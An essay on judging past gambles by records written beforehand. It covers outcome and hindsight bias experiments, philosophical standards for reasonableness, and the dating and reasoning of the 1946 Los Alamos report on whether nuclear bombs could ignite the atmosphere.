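# Written Risk Estimates as a Safeguard Against Judging Past Gambles by Their Outcomes

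## The case for judging a gamble by what was written beforehand

A written risk estimate states how likely a decision's bad outcomes are and how bad they would be, before anyone knows how the decision will turn out. Physicists, engineers, physicians and AI developers write such estimates mainly to help them decide. Afterwards, a reviewer can also use the estimate to judge whether the choice was reasonable at the time, instead of judging it by its result.

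An example shows why someone might judge a gamble by what was written beforehand. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave their subjects the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has made him give up work he enjoys, and it interferes with travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. He decides to have it. Now suppose that two such men, Ellis and Ford, make this choice with the same information and for the same reasons. Ellis survives the operation, but Ford dies during it.

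Without the operation, each man can expect about ten more years, in pain. With it, he has a 92% chance of fifteen more years and an 8% chance of none, if 70 is read as the life expectancy of those who survive. That averages 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, so the operation is better by nearly four years, even without counting the pain. A man who greatly fears dying soon could still refuse, and Baron and Hershey picked 8% because their pilot work suggested that the choice would look difficult at that figure. But both men's choices should be judged the same way, because nobody knew on the day Ford chose that he would die.

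Decision analysts regard this as elementary. Poker players have a word, "resulting", for the habit of ignoring it. Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statistician Mark Otto, crosses the quality of a decision with its result:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win | Bad beat |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

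If the operation was a good bet, Ellis had a deserved win and Ford had a bad beat, a good decision that turned out badly. Otto thinks dumb luck, a bad decision that turns out well, does the most damage, because people who succeed this way learn to repeat the decision. It is difficult to sort cases like these because someone has to judge the decision without looking at the outcome. In Otto's own example, from the regulation of duck hunting, a model still prescribed a liberal season in a dry year with low duck counts, and the technical team accepted it. The regulators then took less than the full season. Otto leaves open whether the team decided well or was lucky.

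### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Knowing the result can distort a review in two ways. *Outcome bias* is rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, even though the result adds nothing to what the judge knows about how someone made it. A reviewer who accepts that the risk was 8% but still marks Ford down shows outcome bias. *Hindsight bias* is overestimating how predictable an outcome was after learning it. A reviewer who hears of Ford's death and concludes that the risk must have looked more like 30% shows hindsight bias, and may then condemn the decision by reasoning correctly from the wrong number.

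Otto illustrates hindsight with two lines on a statistician's chart. A one-step-ahead forecast uses only the data available so far, so it lags for a few periods when the series jumps. A smoothed estimate also uses later data, so it follows the jump as if it had been expected. Judging an old decision with today's knowledge is like marking last week's forecast against a smoothed line that includes this week's data.

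The qualification in the definition of outcome bias matters because results are often fair evidence. Baron and Hershey distinguish between information that only the decision-maker had, information that only the judge has, and information that both share. When the decision-maker knew things the judge does not, the judge may reasonably treat a bad result as a clue to what those things were. If Ford's surgeon had privately told him something alarming, Ford's death would be weak evidence of that warning. A record made at the time shares the decision-maker's knowledge with the judge, and the more of it the record includes, the less reason the judge has to rely on the result.

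An *ex ante estimate* is a judgement, made before the outcome is known, of how likely and how bad an outcome would be. A *contemporaneous record* is a document written at the time of the decision, before its outcome was known, and not altered since. Either can exist without the other. Ford may have had a clear estimate in his head and never written it down, and the hospital may hold a contemporaneous record, his signed consent, that contains no estimate. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) tells staff who review cases to consider the information known at the time of a decision before they give feedback. That is sound advice, but without a document the staff have to rely on memories that hindsight has already affected.

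### Belief, evidence and fact

"Reasonable at the time" is still ambiguous. The philosopher Derek Parfit separated three senses of "wrong", which The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* sets out and criticises. An act can be one that would be wrong if we knew all the morally relevant facts, one that would be wrong if our beliefs were true, or one that would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe and those beliefs were true. Applied to the review of decisions, these senses give three standards:

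- The *belief standard* judges a decision by what the decision-makers believed.
- The *evidence standard* judges it by what the evidence available at the time supported.
- The *fact standard* judges it by how things really stood, whether or not anyone could have known.

For Ellis and Ford, belief and evidence agree: both men thought the risk was 8%, and the hospital's figures supported them. Suppose, though, that Ford's heart had a defect that no test could have found and that made the operation fatal for him. Then by the fact standard Ford chose wrongly and Ellis rightly. (If the deaths were pure chance, like a roulette wheel, there was no hidden fact to find, and the fact standard has only the result to work with.)

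Two more patients hold beliefs that differ from their evidence. Grant believes his risk is 8%, but he has ignored a letter in which his surgeon puts it at 60% for someone in his condition. At 60%, the operation offers an average of 0.4 × 15 = 6 years, compared with ten without it. Hale's evidence supports 8%, but he believes a rumour that the figure is 60% and has the operation anyway. Both men survive the operation.

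| | Belief standard | Evidence standard | Fact standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ellis** | Reasonable | Reasonable | Right |
| **Ford** | Reasonable | Reasonable | Wrong |
| **Grant** | Reasonable | Unreasonable | Right |
| **Hale** | Unreasonable | Reasonable | Right |

The strongest argument against the fact standard is a case by Frank Jackson, which Kiesewetter (2011) uses in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*. Jill, a physician, is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Clearly she should give A. Yet under the fact standard she should give whichever of B and C is the cure, so A is the only drug she knows to be the wrong choice. Defenders reply that what Jill ought to do is a separate question from what she deserves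 blame for. Kiesewetter answers that this distinction leaves Jill with no guidance towards the only sensible choice.

The fact standard still has some appeal. If a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill that she ought to give C, that sounds right, even though Jill's own evidence favoured A. Kiesewetter considers this part of the most serious challenge to his view and tries to answer it by examining the role of time in such judgements. Someone reviewing a gamble afterwards also has extra knowledge, but it is too late to advise the person who made the decision.

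Kiesewetter objects that, under the belief standard, people could escape a duty simply by not believing an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence, as in Grant's case. However, belief does seem to be the right test for blame. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011), a summary of Parfit's chapter, describes a doctor who gives a patient a treatment that he believes will kill him but that saves him. We blame this doctor despite the lucky result.

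How useful a written estimate is depends on the standard a reviewer applies. A bare figure, such as "8%", is evidence of what the decision-maker believed. To apply the evidence standard, a reviewer also needs the data and reasoning behind the figure. Under the fact standard, the record is useful only as a clue to the actual circumstances at the time.

### The kinds of record

People write these documents in several forms. A *technical safety report* is specialists' analysis of whether a particular experiment or device could cause a particular disaster, such as the 1946 report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a *pre-mortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. A *decision log* is a dated note of a choice, the reasons for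 it, the alternatives and the expected results. An *AI developer's risk assessment* describes the dangers of the developer's models. It may be part of a *system card*, the document on tests and safeguards published with a model, or stand alone, like the periodic *Risk Report* in which Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risk from its models.

A written risk estimate does not have to include a probability. A pre-mortem produces a list of possible causes of failure, and a safety case may conclude only that the risk is acceptable.

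### The argument in six premises

The case for judging by the record runs as follows:

1. Knowing the outcome distorts a reviewer's judgement of the decision.
2. The record dates from before the outcome.
3. It states something definite enough to judge.
4. The estimate in it was sincere and well founded.
5. Reviewers who read the record judge by it.
6. Once they have the record, the outcome adds little.

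So reviewers should judge the decision by the record and ignore the result. This argument depends on all six premises. Someone who was 90% sure of each, and treated them as independent, would be only 53% sure that all six were true. Some premises can also hold for one document and fail for another.

**Premise 1** requires evidence that the outcome's influence is a distortion and not a sensible inference. Baron and Hershey allow that someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. The premise therefore concerns only the outcome's influence on a reviewer who already knows what the decision-maker knew.

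The literature on moral luck also raises a more radical objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) begins from the principle that we are morally assessable only for what depends on factors under our control. If two drivers take every precaution and a dog runs under the wheels of one, neither seems to deserve a worse verdict. Yet we blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim tripped just as the bullet arrived. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, considers the view that luck cannot vindicate a choice we would have condemned had it ended badly, and says this view seems wrong. Bernard Williams imagined a Gauguin who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams thought we will judge him differently depending on whether he becomes a great painter (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004).

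Those who deny moral luck reply that we seldom know exactly what people intended or how committed they were, and that success is some evidence of both. On this account, we use the outcome as a substitute for missing knowledge of the person's mind, and a good enough record would make the outcome unnecessary. If results instead count in their own right, no record could make them irrelevant to blame, though Ford's reasoning would still be no better or worse than Ellis's.

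Checking a note's date is not enough to establish **Premise 2**, because someone may have edited the text since, or written both a hopeful note and a gloomy one and later produced whichever fitted the outcome. A note can also predate the outcome but come after the decision. If Ford's surgeon writes up the risk on the evening after agreeing to operate, hindsight has not affected the note, but the surgeon may be justifying the choice with an estimate that played no part in making it.

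Vagueness threatens **premise 3**, since "there is some risk" fits Ellis's survival and Ford's death equally well. Numbers can mislead too. A *bound* states that a probability is no higher than a given figure, and a reader who takes "at most 20%" for a best estimate will overestimate how worried the author was. In a variant of the heart case, Baron and Hershey told their subjects that one study at the hospital put the risk of death at 12% and another at 4%, with no reason to prefer either. A reader given only the average, 8%, would not know that the studies disagreed.

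Reviewers often ask what someone should have done "given only" what the record contains. The Philosophers' Magazine questions whether the phrase makes sense, because no short list of facts settles what anyone ought to do. Whether a promise is binding, for instance, depends on whether the person made it freely. Likewise, an estimated risk of 8% supports the operation only if there was no safer treatment, which the record may not show.

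**Premise 4** requires the written estimate to be sincere, to meet the belief standard, and well founded, to meet the evidence standard. If Grant had written down his 8%, the note would have been sincere but badly founded. A clinic that wrote 8% while believing 60% would have produced an insincere note. Anyone who expects a reviewer to read the record later has a motive to shade it, and Baron and Hershey think outcomes are especially useful as evidence when decision-makers have reason to deceive their evaluators. Reviewers can check an estimator's *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, but this takes many estimates and can't be done from a single operation.

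The evidence for premise 1 also casts doubt on premise 5. Baron and Hershey gave their subjects the 8% figure, and the subjects still rated the decision higher when the patient lived. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20. A written probability should limit hindsight bias, because the reviewer no longer has to guess how the risk looked beforehand. It is less clear that it reduces outcome bias, which appeared in people who had been given the number. Reviewers may also disbelieve the record, or work under rules that set a different standard.

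**Premise 6** depends on how much anyone knew about the risk to begin with. In Baron and Hershey's example, drawing a red card from a pack and putting it back teaches me nothing about the proportion of red cards if I know the pack is ordinary. If I know nothing about the pack, the draw teaches me something I can use the next time I face a similar choice. Similarly, if Ford's 8% rests on thousands of operations, his death hardly changes it. If it was one surgeon's guess about a new procedure, Ford's death is a reason to re-examine it. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) returns to the question of when judging by results is justified.

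## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

To test premise 1, an experimenter has to tell the raters everything the decision-maker knew and vary only the outcome. Baron and Hershey did this in five studies of undergraduates, and in every one the students rated decisions more highly when the outcome was good.

### Five studies with the odds supplied

In the first study, 20 students rated fifteen medical decisions, including the heart operation that Ellis and Ford chose. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) through 0 (no better or worse than the opposite decision) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded the students to judge the quality of the thinking behind each decision. When a physician chose the operation for the patient, the average rating was 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. When the patient chose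 for himself, as Ellis and Ford did, the average was 1.00 if he lived and 0.75 if he died.

A gap of 0.25 from 20 raters is weak evidence by itself, but the gap was larger in other cases. It was largest for a physician's choice between two diagnostic tests. On the figures the students had, the tests were equally good, each giving the patient about a 59% chance of successful treatment. Yet the students rated the choice at −0.07 when the later operation succeeded and at −1.30 when it failed. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70, or about 12% of the scale. Every student rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect.

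These students might have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey addressed this in their third study by using gambles for money. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average. A fair roulette wheel decided whether he won, so he could not have known anything about the outcome that the students didn't. On a longer scale, from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Over four such pairs of gambles, the average gap was 9.9 points, a sixth of the scale.

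The students' ratings also depended on what would have happened otherwise. If the man took the safe $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Outside the laboratory, a reviewer seldom knows how the rejected option would have turned out. For example, when a patient declines an operation, nobody learns whether he would have survived it, so his choice can't be judged by that outcome.

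People often use "bad decision" to mean one that ended badly, and some subjects may have understood the question that way. In the fourth study, Baron and Hershey therefore also asked 29 students to predict how competent the physician would be in future, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. The students learned that somebody else performed the surgery and that the physician had no more relevant information than they did. For each rating, Baron and Hershey counted only the students who said that the outcome should not affect it. A good outcome still raised the rating of the decision by 2.9 points and predicted competence, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 3.4 points. These effects are small, and 62% of the competence comparisons were ties. In half of the surgery cases, the physician had the two conflicting hospital studies, 4% and 12%, instead of a firm 8%. This made no significant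 difference to the outcome bias, but 29 students are too few for a strong test.

In the fifth study, the player who lost had made the better decision. Students in a class on decision making, taught by Baron, imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. The ordinary deck was half red and half black, and the "mystery" deck had unknown proportions. In one version, the classmate drew red from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one, which was a mistake because the red card was evidence that the mystery deck had more red cards than black. In another version, the classmate drew black from the mystery deck and then switched, which was sensible. The students then said how willing they were to let the classmate choose for them again. After the lucky mistake, 13 became more willing and one became less willing.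 After the sensible but unlucky play, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

In this study each student saw only one version, so the effect can't have come from comparing a win with a loss. But 67 of the 111 students did not change their willingness. Outcome bias in these studies is an average effect, and many individual judgements don't show it.

Giving people the odds does not by itself remove the bias. The subjects in all five studies had the relevant information, whether that was the 8%, the 80% or the fact that nobody knew what was in the mystery deck.

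### What the subjects thought they were doing

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects of the first study whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher than failures on average, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

A few subjects in the fourth study and its pilot defended judging decisions by their outcomes. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", as if luck were a personal trait. Others thought it impossible to respect a doctor after a patient's death, or argued that the result matters most when lives are at stake.

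Baron and Hershey expected the bias mainly because judging decisions by their results is usually a useful rule, and people may go on applying it where it doesn't fit. They may have learned it too rigidly, perhaps from seeing others punished when reasonable decisions turned out badly. A second possible cause is attention. After a patient dies in surgery, people may pay more attention to the risk of death as an argument against operating, although the argument was just as good before. To test this, their second study asked 41 students to rate the importance of the considerations for and against each decision. When physicians' surgical decisions had turned out well, the students gave more weight to the considerations in favour. They did not do so for patients' decisions or for diagnostic tests, although outcome bias appeared in both, so attention is at most part of the explanation. Baron and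 Hershey also concede that subjects may not have believed what they were told about the decision-maker's information.

### A larger replication

The first study had only 20 subjects, too few to measure the effect precisely. For *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues registered their plan in advance and gave the heart case to 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, which is closer to a reviewer's usual situation of seeing one decision and one result.

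| Who chose the operation | Study | Patient lived | Patient died | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Psychologists often express such gaps in standard deviations of the ratings, a measure called Cohen's d. In the replication, d was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, which most psychologists would call large or nearly so. The ratings were also more spread out after a death, which suggests that some raters came to see the decision as wrong while others still approved of it. On average, raters still thought it more right than wrong. An effect of this size would probably not lead people to condemn an obviously good decision, but it could easily change their verdict in a close case.

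Before giving a rating, each participant in the replication had to answer four questions correctly, including one about the percentage of patients who die from the operation, so they must all have seen the odds. Another question asked whether the operation had succeeded, and Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn extra attention to the result and enlarged the effect. They also point out that neither study included a group who read no outcome. Without one, we don't know whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. If much of the effect comes from success raising ratings, the main error would be undeserved praise for gambles that succeeded, and reviewing decisions only after disasters would not reveal it.

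The replication added questions about responsibility. The researchers expected people to hold the decision-maker more responsible after a failure, but ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 6.01 after success and 5.51 after failure. In exploratory analysis, the researchers found no sign that these ratings explained the outcome bias. They did find that people who read that the patient had lived were more inclined to think most others would also have chosen the operation, which accounted for roughly 15% of the effect. Aiyer and colleagues treat that figure as provisional.

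The participants' views on whether outcomes should count are a bigger problem for premise 1. In 1988 nearly everyone asked in the first study said outcomes should not count, but in 2023 most people said they should, with averages above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people in 2023 said that they definitely or probably should not consider the outcome. (The article's limitations section describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, which contradicts its analysis.) The 44 still rated successes higher, at 1.71 against 0.96, but the size of that gap is very uncertain because the group is so small.

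So most participants were not failing by their own standards. Some may believe that results themselves affect how much blame someone deserves. Others may have taken "correct", the word on the rating scale, to mean "turned out to be right", which is the fact standard. Or they may have rated the decision first and then, when asked, endorsed what they had just done. I think a narrower form of Premise 1 still holds. If an institution tells its reviewers to apply the belief or evidence standard, reviewers whose verdicts change with the outcome are departing from that standard, whatever they privately think about luck.

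### Hindsight bias without outcome bias

The heart case and the roulette wheel had fixed odds, but reviewers of real decisions often have to reconstruct the odds, which is harder when they know the outcome. In experiments reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students in Israel read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read no outcome, while four other groups each read a different outcome, presented as true.

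In Fischhoff's study, students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Students who read a false report that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four stories. In every one, readers who were told an ending rated it as more likely than readers who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

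Some of this could be sensible learning, since a Gurkha victory is some evidence of how well the Gurkhas fought. Fischhoff therefore asked another group to guess what probabilities other students had given without knowing the ending, because he could check those guesses. Students who knew no ending guessed 26.4% for a British victory, while those who had read that the British won guessed 39.4%. Across the four stories, knowing the ending raised such guesses by an average of 8.7 points. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, the average distortion was 9.2 points, not significantly less than the original 10.8. People also misremember their own earlier forecasts in the same direction.

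Fischhoff's students judged probabilities and never had to rate a decision, so they could show hindsight bias without outcome bias. Suppose one of them learns that the Gurkhas won and decides that this was always 38% likely, which is higher than she would have said beforehand. She could still think the British governor-general, Hastings, was right to fight because the raids had to stop. In the roulette case, a rater who knows that the gambler had an 80% chance of winning, but rates his decision lower because he lost, shows outcome bias without hindsight bias.

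There is more evidence for hindsight bias than for outcome bias, but it is also more mixed. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found that the bias occurs under some conditions, and that its size varies with people's familiarity with the task and with the type of outcome. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average d of 0.60. The preprint *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12.

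FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a further failed replication, from 2024. Its subject and wording are so close to the Brazilian preprint's that both may describe the same data. The atlas lists only one replication of Baron and Hershey, the successful one by Aiyer and colleagues. Hindsight bias therefore seems real but uneven, and a reviewer shouldn't assume that it has shifted every judgement made after the event by ten points.

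A recorded probability is a better remedy for hindsight bias than for outcome bias, so its value depends on which bias distorts judgement more. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) report ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. Harmful outcomes made participants think the harm had been more probable, and so attribute more negligence and blame. Where blame arises this way, a credible estimate from before the event should help a good deal. It would not help when people judge a roulette bet by its result, because they already know the odds.

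A written record of the reasons for a decision may help where a numerical risk estimate does not. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and colleagues, in which drawing evaluators' attention to a decision-maker's intentions before they judged the decision reduced outcome bias.

### Experts reviewing their own field

Unlike students and online participants, anaesthesiologists have training in judging medical care. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthesiologists judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

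The cases covered eight recognised kinds of anaesthetic complication, and the raters could plausibly have sat on a review panel. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the cases came from a long-running study of closed claims. Independent reviewers in that study decided whether substandard care had contributed to injuries, and its investigators wanted to know how biased those reviewers were.

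The experiment is weaker evidence of outcome bias in the strict sense than the roulette study, because an anaesthesiologist who reads of permanent damage might infer a lapse that the case summary omits. That inference would be wrong here, since the researchers had invented half of the endings, but the raters couldn't know that. The experiment is a better guide to professional review than the roulette study, because real reviewers also work from incomplete files. Despite their expertise, the raters judged the care by the injury that followed.

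### From individual raters to historians and inquiries

In all these experiments, individuals read short descriptions and judge people who have nothing at stake. An official reviewer may have months, thousands of documents and colleagues who disagree, and may have to publish reasons that the accused can answer. Any of these conditions could reduce the bias or increase it, and the experiments do not show which happens. An increase is possible because a panel that agrees on a distorted account will defend it better than a single participant would.

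Historians have to choose their facts, a problem that the vignettes mostly remove. Fischhoff's students all read the same passage, but the ending changed which parts they thought important. According to one sentence, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those who read that the British won rated this sentence's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. A historian who knows who won may leave out a sentence that seems less relevant, and readers will then find the result as predictable as the historian did.

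In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff recalls that Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor influenced his work from the beginning. The book traced how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals that were buried in noise. A record from the time that preserves the noise as well as the signals gives a historian some protection against this bias, but a one-line probability does not.

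Inquiries also lack a comparison, because governments rarely set up commissions to examine policies that turned out well. Baron and Hershey could detect the bias because they compared judgements of the same decision with good and bad outcomes. An inquiry could borrow Caplan and colleagues' method and give some of its experts the same file with a different outcome, but this would work only if the real outcome were not already well known.

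## Was it written before the outcome? The 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere

Premise 2 is that the record dates from before the outcome. Popular accounts often misdate one of the most famous risk estimates in the history of science, even though this premise seems the easiest of the six to check, because most documents carry a date.

On 16 July 1945, physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, some of them had worried that the heat of such a bomb might start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller that the Los Alamos laboratory filed as LA-602, explains why this was not to be expected. The report dates from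 1946, the year after the test. Even so, writers often cite it as the calculation that cleared Trinity, and in one popular version of the story Teller and Konopinski announce its findings six months before the test.

### April or August

The month is less certain. The physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences (IF PAN) gives April 1946 in a notice for a discussion of the report. Other citations give 14 August 1946, and a document-room stamp on the scanned copy appears to read 23 August. The stamp shows only when that copy arrived, but a delay of nine days is more plausible than one of four months, so August is more likely.

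The four months matter here because in July 1946 the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll, one of them underwater, in a series called Operation Crossroads.

| Explosion | Date | LA-602, if from April 1946 | LA-602, if from 14 August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 16 July 1945 | Later | Later |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 6 and 9 August 1945 | Later | Later |
| Crossroads | 1 and 25 July 1946 | Earlier | Later |
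| Mike, the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb design | 1 November 1952 | Earlier | Earlier |
| Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded | 30 October 1961 | Earlier | Earlier |

Whichever date is right, LA-602 was written after Trinity, so it is not a contemporaneous record of the decision to go ahead with that test. If the better-supported date is right, the same is true of Crossroads. LA-602 was written before the hydrogen bomb tests, which worried its authors more.

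The last row shows that an early date is not enough. LA-602 existed before Soviet officials approved the Tsar Bomba, but the US government kept it secret until the 1970s, so those officials presumably never read it.

### Energy gained and energy lost

A nuclear explosion heats the air around it until nitrogen nuclei move fast enough for some of them to fuse, which releases energy. If that energy heats the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction spreads. But hot air also loses energy, because the fast nuclei pass some of theirs to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. The X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can sustain itself only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

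Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated both rates over a range of temperatures. They called the ratio of the loss rate to the gain rate the "safety factor" (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). At a safety factor of 2, the air radiates energy twice as fast as it gains it, so it cools. Below 1, the air would heat itself.

The gain rate depends on the number of nitrogen nuclei, their speed, the energy each fusion releases and how often a collision leads to fusion. Physicists express this last factor as a *cross-section*, the effective target size of a nucleus, measured in barns. Nobody had measured the cross-section for two nitrogen nuclei. The three authors adopted what they called a policy of exaggerating the dangers. They assumed that the nuclei fused whenever they touched, which gave a cross-section of about two barns. In one version of the calculation,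 they kept this figure even for slow nuclei, which electrical repulsion would usually keep apart. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and a helium nucleus. They also assumed that all of this energy went first to other nuclei and not straight to the electrons.

Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and the abstract gives the lowest safety factor as about 1.6, at a temperature just beyond 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke say that a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees.

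A safety factor of 1.6 is lower than engineers often require for a bridge, but the real ratio was probably much higher, because "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overstates the energy gains. For comparison, it cites measured cross-sections for neutrons striking nitrogen, which peaked at only about an eighth of a barn, a sixteenth of the value it assumes for nitrogen striking nitrogen. However, the safety factor compares two rates within a model, so a reader can't convert it into the probability that the model is wrong.

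The second part of the argument is about how much air a bomb would have to heat. Fusion products fly a long way through air before they stop, so a small hot region would lose most of their energy to the cold air outside. The report uses a sphere 57 metres in radius, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus carries 15 MeV on average, so heating the nuclei alone would take 6 × 10³² MeV. Trinity released about 25 kilotons, or 6.5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the sphere would have taken all the energy of some 900,000 Trinity bombs.

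Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that only bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres could reach the dangerous temperatures, a limit that is unusually easy to apply to later decisions. The core of the Mike device was a cylinder about six metres tall and two metres across, or roughly 20 cubic metres, well below the limit they had stated six years earlier. They also warned that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of the same energy, because less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb.

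If someone built a large enough bomb, another effect would help stop the reaction. In a big enough mass of hot air, X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and take still more energy from them. (This is a form of Compton scattering, named after Arthur Compton, who appears below.) The authors expected this to stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" states its conclusion less confidently on the last page than in the abstract. The abstract ends by calling a chain reaction in air impossible. The last page calls it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could propagate, and allows a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" could maintain itself. Even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres, it warns, might cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock and the radioactive contamination.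 It calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

The further work came in the 1950s. According to an article from Y-12, a nuclear plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the young physicist Alex Zucker began work on a machine to accelerate nitrogen nuclei in the spring of 1951 and spent about nine months designing and installing it. He and Harry Reynolds then measured the cross-section and found it too small for a hydrogen bomb to ignite the air. That would put the measurement in about 1952, the year of Mike, but the article does not date it. Without knowing whether the measurement came before Mike, we can't credit the people who approved the test with having checked. The accounts also disagree about whether the experimenters were told the purpose of the work. In Y-12's version, Zucker's superiors asked him whether a hydrogen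 bomb could ignite the atmosphere. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Zucker recalled that for security reasons nobody directly told the experimenters why anyone wanted the data.

### What survives from before Trinity

If LA-602 came too late, the case for Trinity has to be based on whatever the physicists calculated between 1942 and July 1945. Most of the evidence about those calculations comes from people who described them afterwards.

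The worry arose at a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Teller, Konopinski and Hans Bethe among those present. Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what happened in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published as a transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller came in one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the nitrogen in the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe did his own calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He remembered that Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer too after he returned.

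Compton remembered a less settled outcome. Wiescher and Langanke report from his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that he and Oppenheimer discussed the problem at a lake in Michigan and concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that no runaway reaction could happen. Yet no measured cross-sections existed when the physicists tested the bomb three years later, so if Compton's memory was right, the project went ahead without those experiments. The theoretical work may have persuaded everyone that they could do without them, but no surviving document records that decision.

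The most promising missing document is an unpublished report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote on the subject in 1943. Historians have a reference to it as LA-001, but that number is suspiciously close to LA-1, the *Los Alamos Primer* of introductory lectures at the laboratory, so the reference may be garbled. Bethe's interview supports the existence of some such report. He recalled that Teller put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos and that "one or two very good papers" settled the question, though one of those could be LA-602 itself. Time's *The Work of Many Men*, which relays Teller's history of the hydrogen bomb, also places Konopinski's proof between the founding of Los Alamos in 1943 and Hiroshima.

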